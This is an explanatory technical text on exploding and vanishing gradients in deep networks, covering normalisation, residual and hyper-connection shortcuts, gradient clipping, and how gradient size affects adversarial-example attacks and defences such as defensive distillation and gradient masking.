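Normalisation rescales the signals at every training step. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, replaces each neuron's weighted sum $z$ with

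$$\tilde z = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's weighted sums over the mini-batch. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. Layer normalisation uses the same formula but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons in a layer for a single example, so the result doesn't depend on the rest of the mini-batch.

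Both methods make a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights. If all the weights double, $z - \mu$ and $s$ double too, and $\tilde z$ stays the same. The weight gradient halves, because a step of a given size is half as large relative to the weights. Larger weights therefore have smaller gradients, which slows their growth.

But this also means designers can no longer set $\chi$ to 1 by choosing the weight variance. In a plain network with batch normalisation, $\chi$ is above 1 at initialisation whatever the variance. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) proved this for wide, fully connected networks.

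For ReLU, a short calculation shows where the growth comes from. Suppose a neuron's normalised sums have mean 0 and variance 1 over a large mini-batch. The ReLU halves their mean square, and with a weight variance of $1/N$ the next layer's weighted sums also have a mean square of 1/2. ReLU outputs are never negative, though, so part of this signal is the same for every example. That common part contributes $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16, to the mean square. Batch normalisation subtracts it, which leaves a variance of about 0.34, and then stretches the remainder back to a variance of 1. In the backward pass, the stretching multiplies the squared gradient by $1/0.34$, while the ReLU halves it:

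$$\chi = \frac{1/2}{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)} = \frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467.$$

Yang and colleagues derive this value for large mini-batches. The gradient's squared length grows by 47% per layer and its length by 21%, so the length grows about 14,000-fold over fifty layers. Without batch normalisation, the same network with He initialisation would have $\chi = 1$.

Layer normalisation avoids the problem in this case. It subtracts the mean over neurons, which is close to zero in a wide random layer, so the variance stays at 1/2 and the calculation gives $\chi = 1$.

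Yang and colleagues showed that changing the activation function does not stop gradients from exploding under batch normalisation. Gradients grow most slowly in a purely linear network, where the growth disappears as the mini-batch gets larger. At least at initialisation, this result contradicts the original batch normalisation paper's conjecture that the method might bring the singular values of layer Jacobians close to 1.

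In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ReLU networks with batch normalisation could not learn MNIST when they had more than about 50 layers, whatever the mini-batch size. Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained successfully even though their gradients exploded at first. To find out why, the researchers recorded the weights and gradients over the first ten training steps. The early layers had very large gradients, so the first update made their weights very large. Normalisation then scaled down the gradients of these weights, and after a single step the gradients were about the same size in many layers.

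In deeper networks, this correction goes too far. The gradients explode at initialisation, so the first update enlarges the early weights so much that their gradients vanish one step later, and the early layers then hardly change.

Yang and colleagues trained deeper networks by making the activation functions more nearly linear, for instance by starting with a larger shift $\beta$ so that more ReLU inputs are positive. They also raised $\epsilon$, a usually tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With $\epsilon$ close to 1, the gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks became trainable.

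### Why a shortcut preserves the gradient

In a residual network, block $l$ computes $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. If $G_l$ is the Jacobian of the branch $F_l$, the Jacobian of the whole block is $I + G_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For three blocks, the product expands to

$$(I+G_3)(I+G_2)(I+G_1) = I + G_1 + G_2 + G_3 + G_2G_1 + G_3G_1 + G_3G_2 + G_3G_2G_1.$$

Each term is one route back through the network, going either through or around the branch at every block, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$ routes. A plain network has only the last term, which goes through every branch. Even if that term vanishes, the first term carries the gradient from the output back to every earlier block at full size.

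If each branch multiplies the gradient by 0.1, fifty such layers in a plain network multiply it by $10^{-50}$, whereas fifty residual blocks multiply it by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. The shortcut prevents the gradient from vanishing, but the paths through the branches add up to a moderate explosion. The branches could also cancel the identity term if $G_l$ were close to $-I$, though this is unlikely with random weights.

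Gradient growth in residual networks can be much worse at initialisation. If each random branch alone preserves the squared gradient, adding the shortcut doubles it at every block, so fifty blocks multiply it by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Normalisation inside the branches largely solves this. The signal on the shortcut accumulates, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, and normalisation at the start of each branch divides that branch's squared gradient by this variance. Block $l$ then multiplies the total squared gradient by only about $1 + 1/l$, and the product over fifty blocks is about 51.

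Batch normalisation therefore works much better with shortcuts than without them. Yang and colleagues' result applies only to plain networks, and they cite earlier studies that found that batch normalisation helps gradients in residual networks.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping acts on the finished weight gradient and leaves the layer Jacobians as they are. Let $g$ be the gradient for all the weights together and $c$ a chosen limit on its length. Before each update, the training program replaces $g$ with

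$$g \leftarrow \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right) g.$$

Gradient clipping scales any gradient longer than a threshold $c$ down to length $c$, without changing its direction, and leaves shorter gradients unchanged. This prevents a single huge gradient from moving the weights too far in one update.

Clipping, like lowering the learning rate, cannot change the ratio between the layers' updates. Take $c = 1$ and suppose the gradient has exploded to length 100 in the early layers but has length 1 in the late layers. Clipping reduces these lengths to about 1 and 0.01, so the late layers barely learn on that step. If the gradient has vanished to $10^{-8}$ in the early layers, the total length is about 1 and clipping has almost no effect. No choice of $c$ can restore the early layers' gradient, because clipping never enlarges a gradient.

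Some optimisers enlarge small gradients. RMSProp divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradient, which evens out the step sizes across layers. Yang and colleagues repeated their batch normalisation experiment with RMSProp and found almost the same limit on trainable depth, so evening out the step sizes was evidently not enough to train deeper networks.

*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) criticises clipping because, depending on the limit, it may fail to prevent training from diverging or may slow learning too much. In the paper's 12-layer Transformer, the largest singular value of each weight matrix increasingly dominated the others as training went on. In one run, the loss jumped from 4 to 7 around step 85,800, while the gradient spiked and this dominance increased sharply. A run with half the learning rate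 stayed stable.

The paper proves upper bounds on the gradient's size that rise with the largest singular values, but only for a simplified one-layer Transformer. For deeper networks, the evidence is the timing of the spikes and the success of the proposed remedy, which evens out the singular values when the gradient spikes. The remedy could restore training even after a failure. Good initial weights don't guarantee stability tens of thousands of steps later.

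### Hyper-connections: an altered shortcut that exploded

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single shortcut with several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to all of them, and a small matrix of learned weights mixes the streams on the way past. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams, one layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + w_l\, F_l(r_l X_l),$$

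where $r_l$ holds the reading weights, $w_l$ the writing weights and $H_l$ is the mixing matrix. In an ordinary residual network, the route that avoids every branch contributes the identity matrix. Here it contributes the product $H_{L-1} \cdots H_{l+1} H_l$, which can vanish or explode like any other product of matrices.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, measured this product in a language model with 27 billion parameters. It defined the forward gain as the product's largest absolute row sum and the backward gain as its largest absolute column sum. An ordinary shortcut has a gain of exactly 1, but with hyper-connections the gain peaked at about 3,000. Growth of 14% per matrix over 60 mixing matrices would be enough to produce that gain.

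Around step 12,000, this model's loss surged while its gradient norm became unstable. At this size, training still recovered from the explosion well enough for the model to beat an ordinary residual model on all eight benchmarks, for example by 48.9% to 43.8% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), Xie and colleagues' solution, require every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic. Such a matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. Every new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones. If $A$ and $B$ are doubly stochastic and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

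$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}) = A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}.$$

The rows of the product $AB$ therefore also sum to 1, and so do its columns, by the same argument. Its entries are also nonnegative, so the product of any number of doubly stochastic matrices is doubly stochastic. No singular value of such a matrix exceeds 1, so gradients cannot explode along the shortcut. The average of the streams passes through unchanged, so here too the shortcut keeps a path with a gain of 1.

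To obtain these matrices, the network computes unconstrained numbers and takes their exponentials to make them positive. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm then alternately rescales the columns and rows to sum to 1. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, so the result is only approximately doubly stochastic. The gain of the product reached about 1.6 instead of the ideal 1, which is still about 2,000 times smaller than before. The constrained 27-billion-parameter model trained without the surge, and its final loss was 0.021 below that of the ordinary residual model. Training with four streams took 6.7% longer.

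DeepSeek (2026) has since used mHC in its V4 models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The company reports that unconstrained hyper-connections frequently became numerically unstable when it stacked many layers.

### What the constraint leaves open

Wang and Qiu (2026) warn in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that the rescaling algorithm converges slowly on some inputs. If 20 rounds are too few, the matrix may not be doubly stochastic, and its norm is then no longer controlled. For four streams, they reduce the problem to minimizing a smooth function of three variables, which Newton's method does quickly. Their version reached speedups of 20 times or more on large batches, with errors orders of magnitude smaller.

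The constraint also applies only to the mixing matrices. In mHC the writing weights can be as large as 2, so a layer's output may double as it enters the streams. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports that this repeated amplification caused extremely large activations in a model with 314 billion parameters and 53 layers. The developers kept the limit at 2 early in training, then gradually lowered it to 1.

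Doubly stochastic matrices don't prevent vanishing either. Consider two streams with the mixing matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average of the two streams passes through at full size, but the difference between them is multiplied by 0.8 in each layer. After fifty layers, about one hundred-thousandth of the original difference remains, plus whatever the branches have added. A gradient that would push the streams apart shrinks at the same rate during backpropagation.

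*cmHC* (2026) calls this over-mixing. In its experiments, blending each mixing matrix with just 4% of a uniform average made the streams much harder to tell apart at the end of the network. But with too little mixing, the streams hardly exchange information and the network behaves like a set of separate shortcuts. The paper therefore adds extra mixing only in the early layers and leaves the later matrices close to the identity.

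DeepSeek's trained model shows a similar pattern. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the smaller V4 model, which has 43 layers, and found that the mixing matrices in the second half of the network were close to the identity. Replacing these matrices with exact identities raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by only 1.9%. Doing the same in the first half raised it by 41%. Replacing each early matrix with its own average over many inputs raised perplexity by 0.2%. The early layers therefore need some mixing, but it hardly matters whether that mixing adapts to the input.

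These tests changed a finished model without retraining it, so they do not show whether a model could learn to do without mixing from the start. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 15-billion-parameter models to compare the designs. The loss was 1.678 with an ordinary shortcut, 1.659 with mHC and 1.660 with four streams that never mix, so learned reading and writing weights alone gave almost all of mHC's benefit. Unconstrained mixing did slightly better, at 1.657, but Zhang and colleagues rejected it because the product of its mixing matrices can explode.

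Zhang and colleagues found that learned reading and writing weights alone, or unconstrained mixing alone, perform about as well as mHC. Xie and colleagues found that mixing accounts for most of the improvement from hyper-connections, but they added the learned reading and writing weights only after the mixing was in place. Whichever component is added first therefore appears to provide most of the improvement, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict.

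The final design, SimpleHC, replaces every mixing matrix with the identity, so the gain along the shortcut is exactly 1 and needs no rescaling algorithm. It also reads the streams once every four sublayers instead of at each one, which kept the added training time to 2.4% at the largest width tested. In the same tests, mHC added between 7% and 27%.

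## How gradient size affects the search for adversarial examples

When gradients vanish with depth, the input gradient shrinks the most. Adversarial training uses this gradient to search for adversarial examples, but its small size usually doesn't affect the most common attacks.

### Why a tiny gradient is enough for an attack

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each component of the input gradient. For any positive number $c$,

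$$\text{sign}(c\,\nabla_x L) = \text{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

so shrinking the whole gradient leaves the attack unchanged. If the input gradient of the single neuron from the first section were a billion times smaller, FGSM would still make exactly the same move. A weight update by gradient descent, by contrast, shrinks along with its gradient.

Under the $\ell_2$ norm, PGD divides the gradient by its length and moves a fixed distance in that direction, so the scale again cancels. However, programs usually set a small minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradient is shorter than this minimum, the $\ell_2$ step shrinks with it, while the sign step keeps its full size.

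A plain ReLU network can therefore be almost untrainable and still easy to attack. In a fifty-layer network, setting the weight variance to half its critical value shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 30 million but doesn't change the signs of its components.

The sign step fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the step leaves the image unchanged. Somewhat larger gradients can also send the attack in the wrong direction if rounding errors are as large as the gradient. A gradient of any size is of little use if its direction changes so quickly that it no longer points toward higher loss by the end of the step.

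The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. A chain of sigmoid neurons that multiplies the gradient by 1/4 per layer would need about 75 layers to get below it. Exploding gradients overflow to infinity above about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and further arithmetic can then produce NaN ("not a number"), which has no meaningful sign. The gradient can reach zero much sooner in the last step of a classifier than through a long stack of layers.

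### How a confident network produces a gradient of zero

A classifier's last layer computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. With two classes, only the margin $m$ matters, which is the correct class's logit minus the other one. The correct class has probability $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

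$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x m, \qquad 1-p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \approx e^{-m}.$$

At a margin of 20, the factor $1-p_y$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The gradient is tiny, but its components still have the same signs as those of $-\nabla_x m$, the direction that lowers the margin fastest. At a margin of 110, the factor is about $2 \times 10^{-48}$, which is too small to represent as a 32-bit floating-point number. Every component of the gradient becomes zero, and the attack stops changing the input.

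Rounding distorts the gradient well before that. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds roughly 17. The loss's derivative with respect to the correct logit, $p_y - 1$, then becomes zero, while the derivative with respect to the wrong logit stays small and positive. The gradient still directs the attack to raise the wrong logit but no longer to lower the correct one.

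None of this makes the network robust. To a first approximation, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $\nabla_x m$. If the margin is 20 and this sum is 1,000, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the margin by about 31, which is enough to change the label. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the margin to 200 and makes the loss gradient round to zero, but the attacker can then lower the margin by about 310, and exactly the same images fool the network. Robustness depends on the ratio between the margin and its gradient, which this rescaling does not change.

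Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted labels. With the original logits, almost all the gradient's components were exactly zero and PGD rarely succeeded. Dividing the logits alone made the attack work and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

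### A loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits

Choosing the right divisor for each network would require the kind of tuning that AutoAttack is meant to avoid. Croce and Hein therefore replaced the cross-entropy loss in one of its PGD attacks with the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 12 for the correct class and 9 and 2 for the others. The loss is $-3/10 = -0.3$. Multiplying all three logits by 100 changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. Adding a constant to all the logits has no effect either. The loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

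The denominator needs the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the loss equal to −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving no gradient. The DLR loss therefore requires at least three classes. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one chosen wrong label at a time and requires at least four classes.

On the defence with the vanishing gradients, accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.3%, but 41.2% under the DLR attack. Another CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the DLR attack. For the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 44.8% and 44.3%, so saturation was hardly a problem there.

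On every model without random components, the DLR attack's robust accuracy was within 12 percentage points of the best attack's result, while the cross-entropy attack's was off by as much as 89 points. The DLR loss cannot help when the network's output is discontinuous. On one defence with a discontinuous classifier, the DLR attack left an accuracy of 32.3%, while Square Attack, which uses random search, left 20.4%. With more queries and restarts, random search reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

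### Defensive distillation and its refutation

Attackers had encountered vanishing softmax gradients several years earlier. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed to protect networks by making their gradients small. They trained a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature. They then used its output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same design, also trained at temperature $T$. To use the second network, they set its temperature back to 1.

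Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of an existing attack from 95.9% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues reported that it could reduce the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$, and took this as a sign that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to its input. Saturation of the softmax could also explain the reduction, because raising the logit margin by 69 shrinks the gradient by about the same factor without moving the boundary between the classes.

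Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that defensive distillation produces larger logits. During training, the distilled network compensates for the division by the temperature $T$ by making its logits about $T$ times larger, and they stay large when the temperature returns to 1. After training at $T = 100$, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

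Carlini and Wagner then repaired the attack, which works by completely changing a small number of pixels. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, ranked the pixels by a slightly different score and picked them one at a time instead of in pairs. On MNIST, the repaired attack made the distilled network classify 96.4% of images as a chosen wrong digit, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, though Carlini and Wagner had adapted it to the distilled one.

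Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), confirmed that the gradients of distilled networks were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero. Three new attacks avoided this problem by using differences between logits, and they succeeded on every image. For a randomly chosen target label, distillation raised the average Euclidean length of the change these attacks needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.60 is still small, and Carlini and Wagner judged the benefit marginal.

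Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resists FGSM. Carlini and Wagner could explain why most of the failed attacks did not work, but they could not explain FGSM, which kept failing even after they divided the logits by $T$. A gradient of zero therefore cannot have been the only obstacle to FGSM's single large step.

### Gradients that vanish because a defence is very deep

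Defensive distillation is an early case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of masking caused by the design of the defence itself. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

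Athalye and colleagues distinguish three classes of gradient problem. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the network is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices. Vanishing and exploding gradients usually arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The repeated runs amount to one extremely deep network, whose gradient is a product of very many Jacobians.

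PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model that has learned what typical images look like to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. The model generates pixels one after another, so the gradient has to pass back through a very long computation. PixelDefend's developers considered an attack on the whole system too difficult, partly because of vanishing gradients, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

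Athalye and colleagues did not need the exact gradient. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the derivative of $g$ should be roughly the identity. They ran the forward pass through both parts but replaced $g$ with the identity in the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

Using an approximate gradient bypasses the whole product of Jacobians. The approximation is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9% with this attack, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

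The attacker can also avoid the problem with a change of variables, writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The attack can then search over $z$ without differentiating through the cleaning step.

Exploding gradients also appeared in the case study, in a defence that randomly switched off neurons and enlarged the remaining outputs to compensate. Enlarging them involved dividing by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradient unstable. Athalye and colleagues had to fix this instability and average the gradient over several random runs. The defence's accuracy then fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

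They also list symptoms of masking that a tester can look for:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- Even an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed none of these symptoms. Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list misses masking in some defences that inject random noise, so passing it does not rule out masking.

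### Training against an attack that has stalled

Gradient masking also weakens adversarial training, which uses the attack to generate training examples. If the input gradient is zero, PGD returns the randomly perturbed image it started from, so the model trains on images with random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with such noise gives almost no protection against FGSM. The training loss would still be low, because it measures only the errors that the attack finds.

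The adversarial training objective rules out gradient masking only if the inner search finds a true maximum. With an imperfect search, the optimiser can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training also ends in gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues' case study includes a defence, thermometer encoding, that was trained against a weak attack. The encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to a pixel then either does nothing or flips a whole digit, so the encoding has no ordinary gradient. The developers built a special attack for these codes, trained the network against seven steps of it and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced this to 67%,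 which is one symptom of gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass and reduced the accuracy to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with PGD on ordinary pixels, kept 47% at the same perturbation budget. The network with the encoding, trained against the weaker attack, was therefore less robust than the one without it. The attack was weak because the encoding is discontinuous, so this is only indirect evidence about gradients that vanish through depth or saturation. But in all these cases, the outer step cannot correct errors that the search never finds.

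### Why a well-initialised network is sensitive to its input

Initialisation rules that keep gradients from vanishing also preserve the gradient with respect to the input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, calculated what this means for an attacker. To first order, an $\ell_\infty$ attack raises the loss by

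$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L\|_1 = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs.

If a linear neuron is connected to all $d$ inputs, its weights need a variance of $1/d$ to keep the signal's size constant, so a typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Random noise of size $\varepsilon$ in each input changes the output by only about $\varepsilon$ regardless of $d$, because most of the contributions cancel. An attacker who changes each input by $\varepsilon$ can choose the signs so that all the contributions add up, which changes the output by about $\varepsilon d/\sqrt{d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

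Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same square-root growth holds for deep ReLU networks with He initialisation, for almost any fully connected or convolutional architecture. This agrees with Hanin's result that the mean squared derivative of an output with respect to an input is exactly $1/n_0$ at any depth. Goodfellow and colleagues had estimated that the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is too fast because they assumed that the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so a freshly initialised network is about 7 times as sensitive to an attack with the same budget.

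This sensitivity would be independent of image size only if each derivative shrank like $1/d$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Smaller initial weights would achieve this, but the forward signal would then fade and a deep network could not be trained. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the scaling used in standard initialisation is incompatible with small input gradients. They also point out that rescaling all the weights changes the loss but not the predicted labels, so smaller weights alone would not move the decision boundaries.

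The proof assumes independent random weights and excludes residual networks. To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and larger images were easier to attack.

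PGD training weakened this dependence, and with a large enough training budget it disappeared. Clean accuracy hardly changed at first but started to fall around the point where the dependence was nearly gone. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same no matter how much the images had been enlarged.

However, the gradients stayed much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew with image size and during training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at initialisation when they are away from the training data. Adversarial training can therefore counteract the sensitivity that comes with good initialisation, but less well on new images.

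### Smaller gradients from reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a network with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, could make its gradients less useful to attackers. The network guessed a label for each image and received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Half the time it drew the guess from its own output probabilities, and the other half it picked a label at random. Only correct guesses produced an update, which was the same as in ordinary cross-entropy training.

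The main comparison used a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Ordinary supervised training took 100 passes through the data, or about 20 minutes, and reached a clean accuracy of 90.7%. Reinforcement learning needed 2,000 passes, or about 300 minutes, and reached 88.5%. The much longer training may therefore explain part of the difference in robustness.

Under a 250-step $\ell_2$ PGD attack with a budget of 7.0, accuracy fell to 5.0% in the supervised network but only to 55.8% in the one trained by reinforcement learning. During the attack, the gradient's length was about 0.6 in the supervised network and 0.1 in the other. The networks differed even more in how consistent the gradient's direction was. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was about 0.8 in the supervised network and −0.2 in the other.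 At 0.3 per step, an attack moving in a constant direction would use the whole budget in 24 steps, but one that keeps reversing makes little progress.

Stronger tests removed most of the advantage:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ PGD, budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy loss | 15.4% | 16.7% |
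| Square Attack (no gradient) | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Adversarial examples made using the supervised network reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 8.3%. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but did not remove them.

The $\ell_2$ results also show signs of masking. A budget of 7.0 allows an average change of about 32 levels out of 255 in every colour value, so an accuracy of 55.8% is suspiciously high. Accuracy also fell only from 71.2% to 69.1% when the budget quadrupled from 0.5 to 2.0.

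Zou and colleagues attribute the small gap under $\ell_\infty$ PGD to the sign step, which discards the gradient's magnitude and is less sensitive to its unstable direction. But their $\ell_2$ attack also divides the gradient by its length, so a smaller magnitude should not have slowed it down, and the unstable direction is a more likely cause. Another possible cause is the lower limit that programs place on the length they divide by. The reported gradient lengths are averages, so many images could still have gradients close to zero. On those images, the limit would leave the $\ell_2$ attack hardly moving, while the sign attack would take full steps.

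Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave results that held up better under stronger attacks. Zou and colleagues trained networks with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning on FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255, using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, accuracy was 36.3% with reinforcement learning and 24.9% with supervised training. Under Square Attack, it was 32.4% and 19.6%. Because Square Attack uses no gradients, gradient masking cannot easily explain this difference. Under $\ell_2$ PGD, the reinforcement-learning network scored lower with adversarial training (48.6%) than without it (55.8%), the reverse of the order under the stronger attacks.

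## Why adversarial training can make gradients vanish in deep plain networks

Careful initialisation gives a deep plain network $\chi = 1$, so the mean squared gradient starts out the same size in every layer. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, argue that adversarial training upsets this balance because making the network less sensitive to its input also shrinks its weights. In a deep plain network, moderate shrinkage is enough to make gradients vanish. In the paper's experiments, deep and narrow plain networks failed under adversarial training, but their weights shrank far too little to explain the failures.

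### The whole network as one random matrix

Earlier mean-field calculations follow the gradient from one layer to the next. An adversarial perturbation depends on all the weights at once, so Kumano and colleagues needed a description of the whole network. A ReLU either passes a value on or sets it to zero, so the network is exactly linear in a small region around almost any input:

$$f(x) = J(x)\,x + a(x), \qquad J(x) = P_{\text{out}}\, D_d W_d \cdots D_1 W_1\, P_{\text{in}}.$$

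Here $d$ is the depth, $W_l$ contains the weights of layer $l$, and $D_l$ contains its activation slopes, as in the layer Jacobian. The fixed random matrices $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ connect the layers of $N$ neurons to the $n_0$ inputs and to the outputs, respectively. $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the whole network, and $a(x)$ is the combined effect of the biases.

Kumano and colleagues proved that in a very wide random network the entries of $J(x)$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance

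$$\frac{\chi^d}{n_0}, \qquad \chi = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}.$$

This distribution is the same for every input, even though $J(x)$ itself changes. About half the neurons are active for any image. At $\chi = 1$ the variance is $1/n_0$ at any depth, which agrees with Hanin's result for networks of finite width. In a test on 10,000 random networks, each with ten layers, one entry of the Jacobian closely followed the predicted distribution when the layers had 5,000 neurons, but not when they had only 10.

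### A bound with depth in the exponent

Kumano and colleagues define the adversarial loss as the largest change in the network's output that an attacker can cause,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_\infty,$$

and train on the sum of this and the ordinary loss. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image.

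The Jacobian's distribution gives a bound on the adversarial loss. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change one output by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in its row of $J$. That row has $n_0$ entries, with an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2\chi^d/(\pi n_0)}$, so

$$L_{\text{adv}} \le \varepsilon\,\kappa\,\chi^{d/2}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{2 n_0}{\pi}}.$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives $\kappa \approx 22.3$. At $\chi = 1$, the bound is about 2.2 for a budget of 0.1 and 6.7 for a budget of 0.3, at any depth. When $\chi$ is above or below 1, depth has a large effect. Over fifty layers, $\chi = 1.1$ multiplies the bound by about 11 and $\chi = 0.9$ multiplies it by about 0.07. Other norms change only the constant $\kappa$, which is 1 for an $\ell_2$ attacker regardless of the number of inputs.

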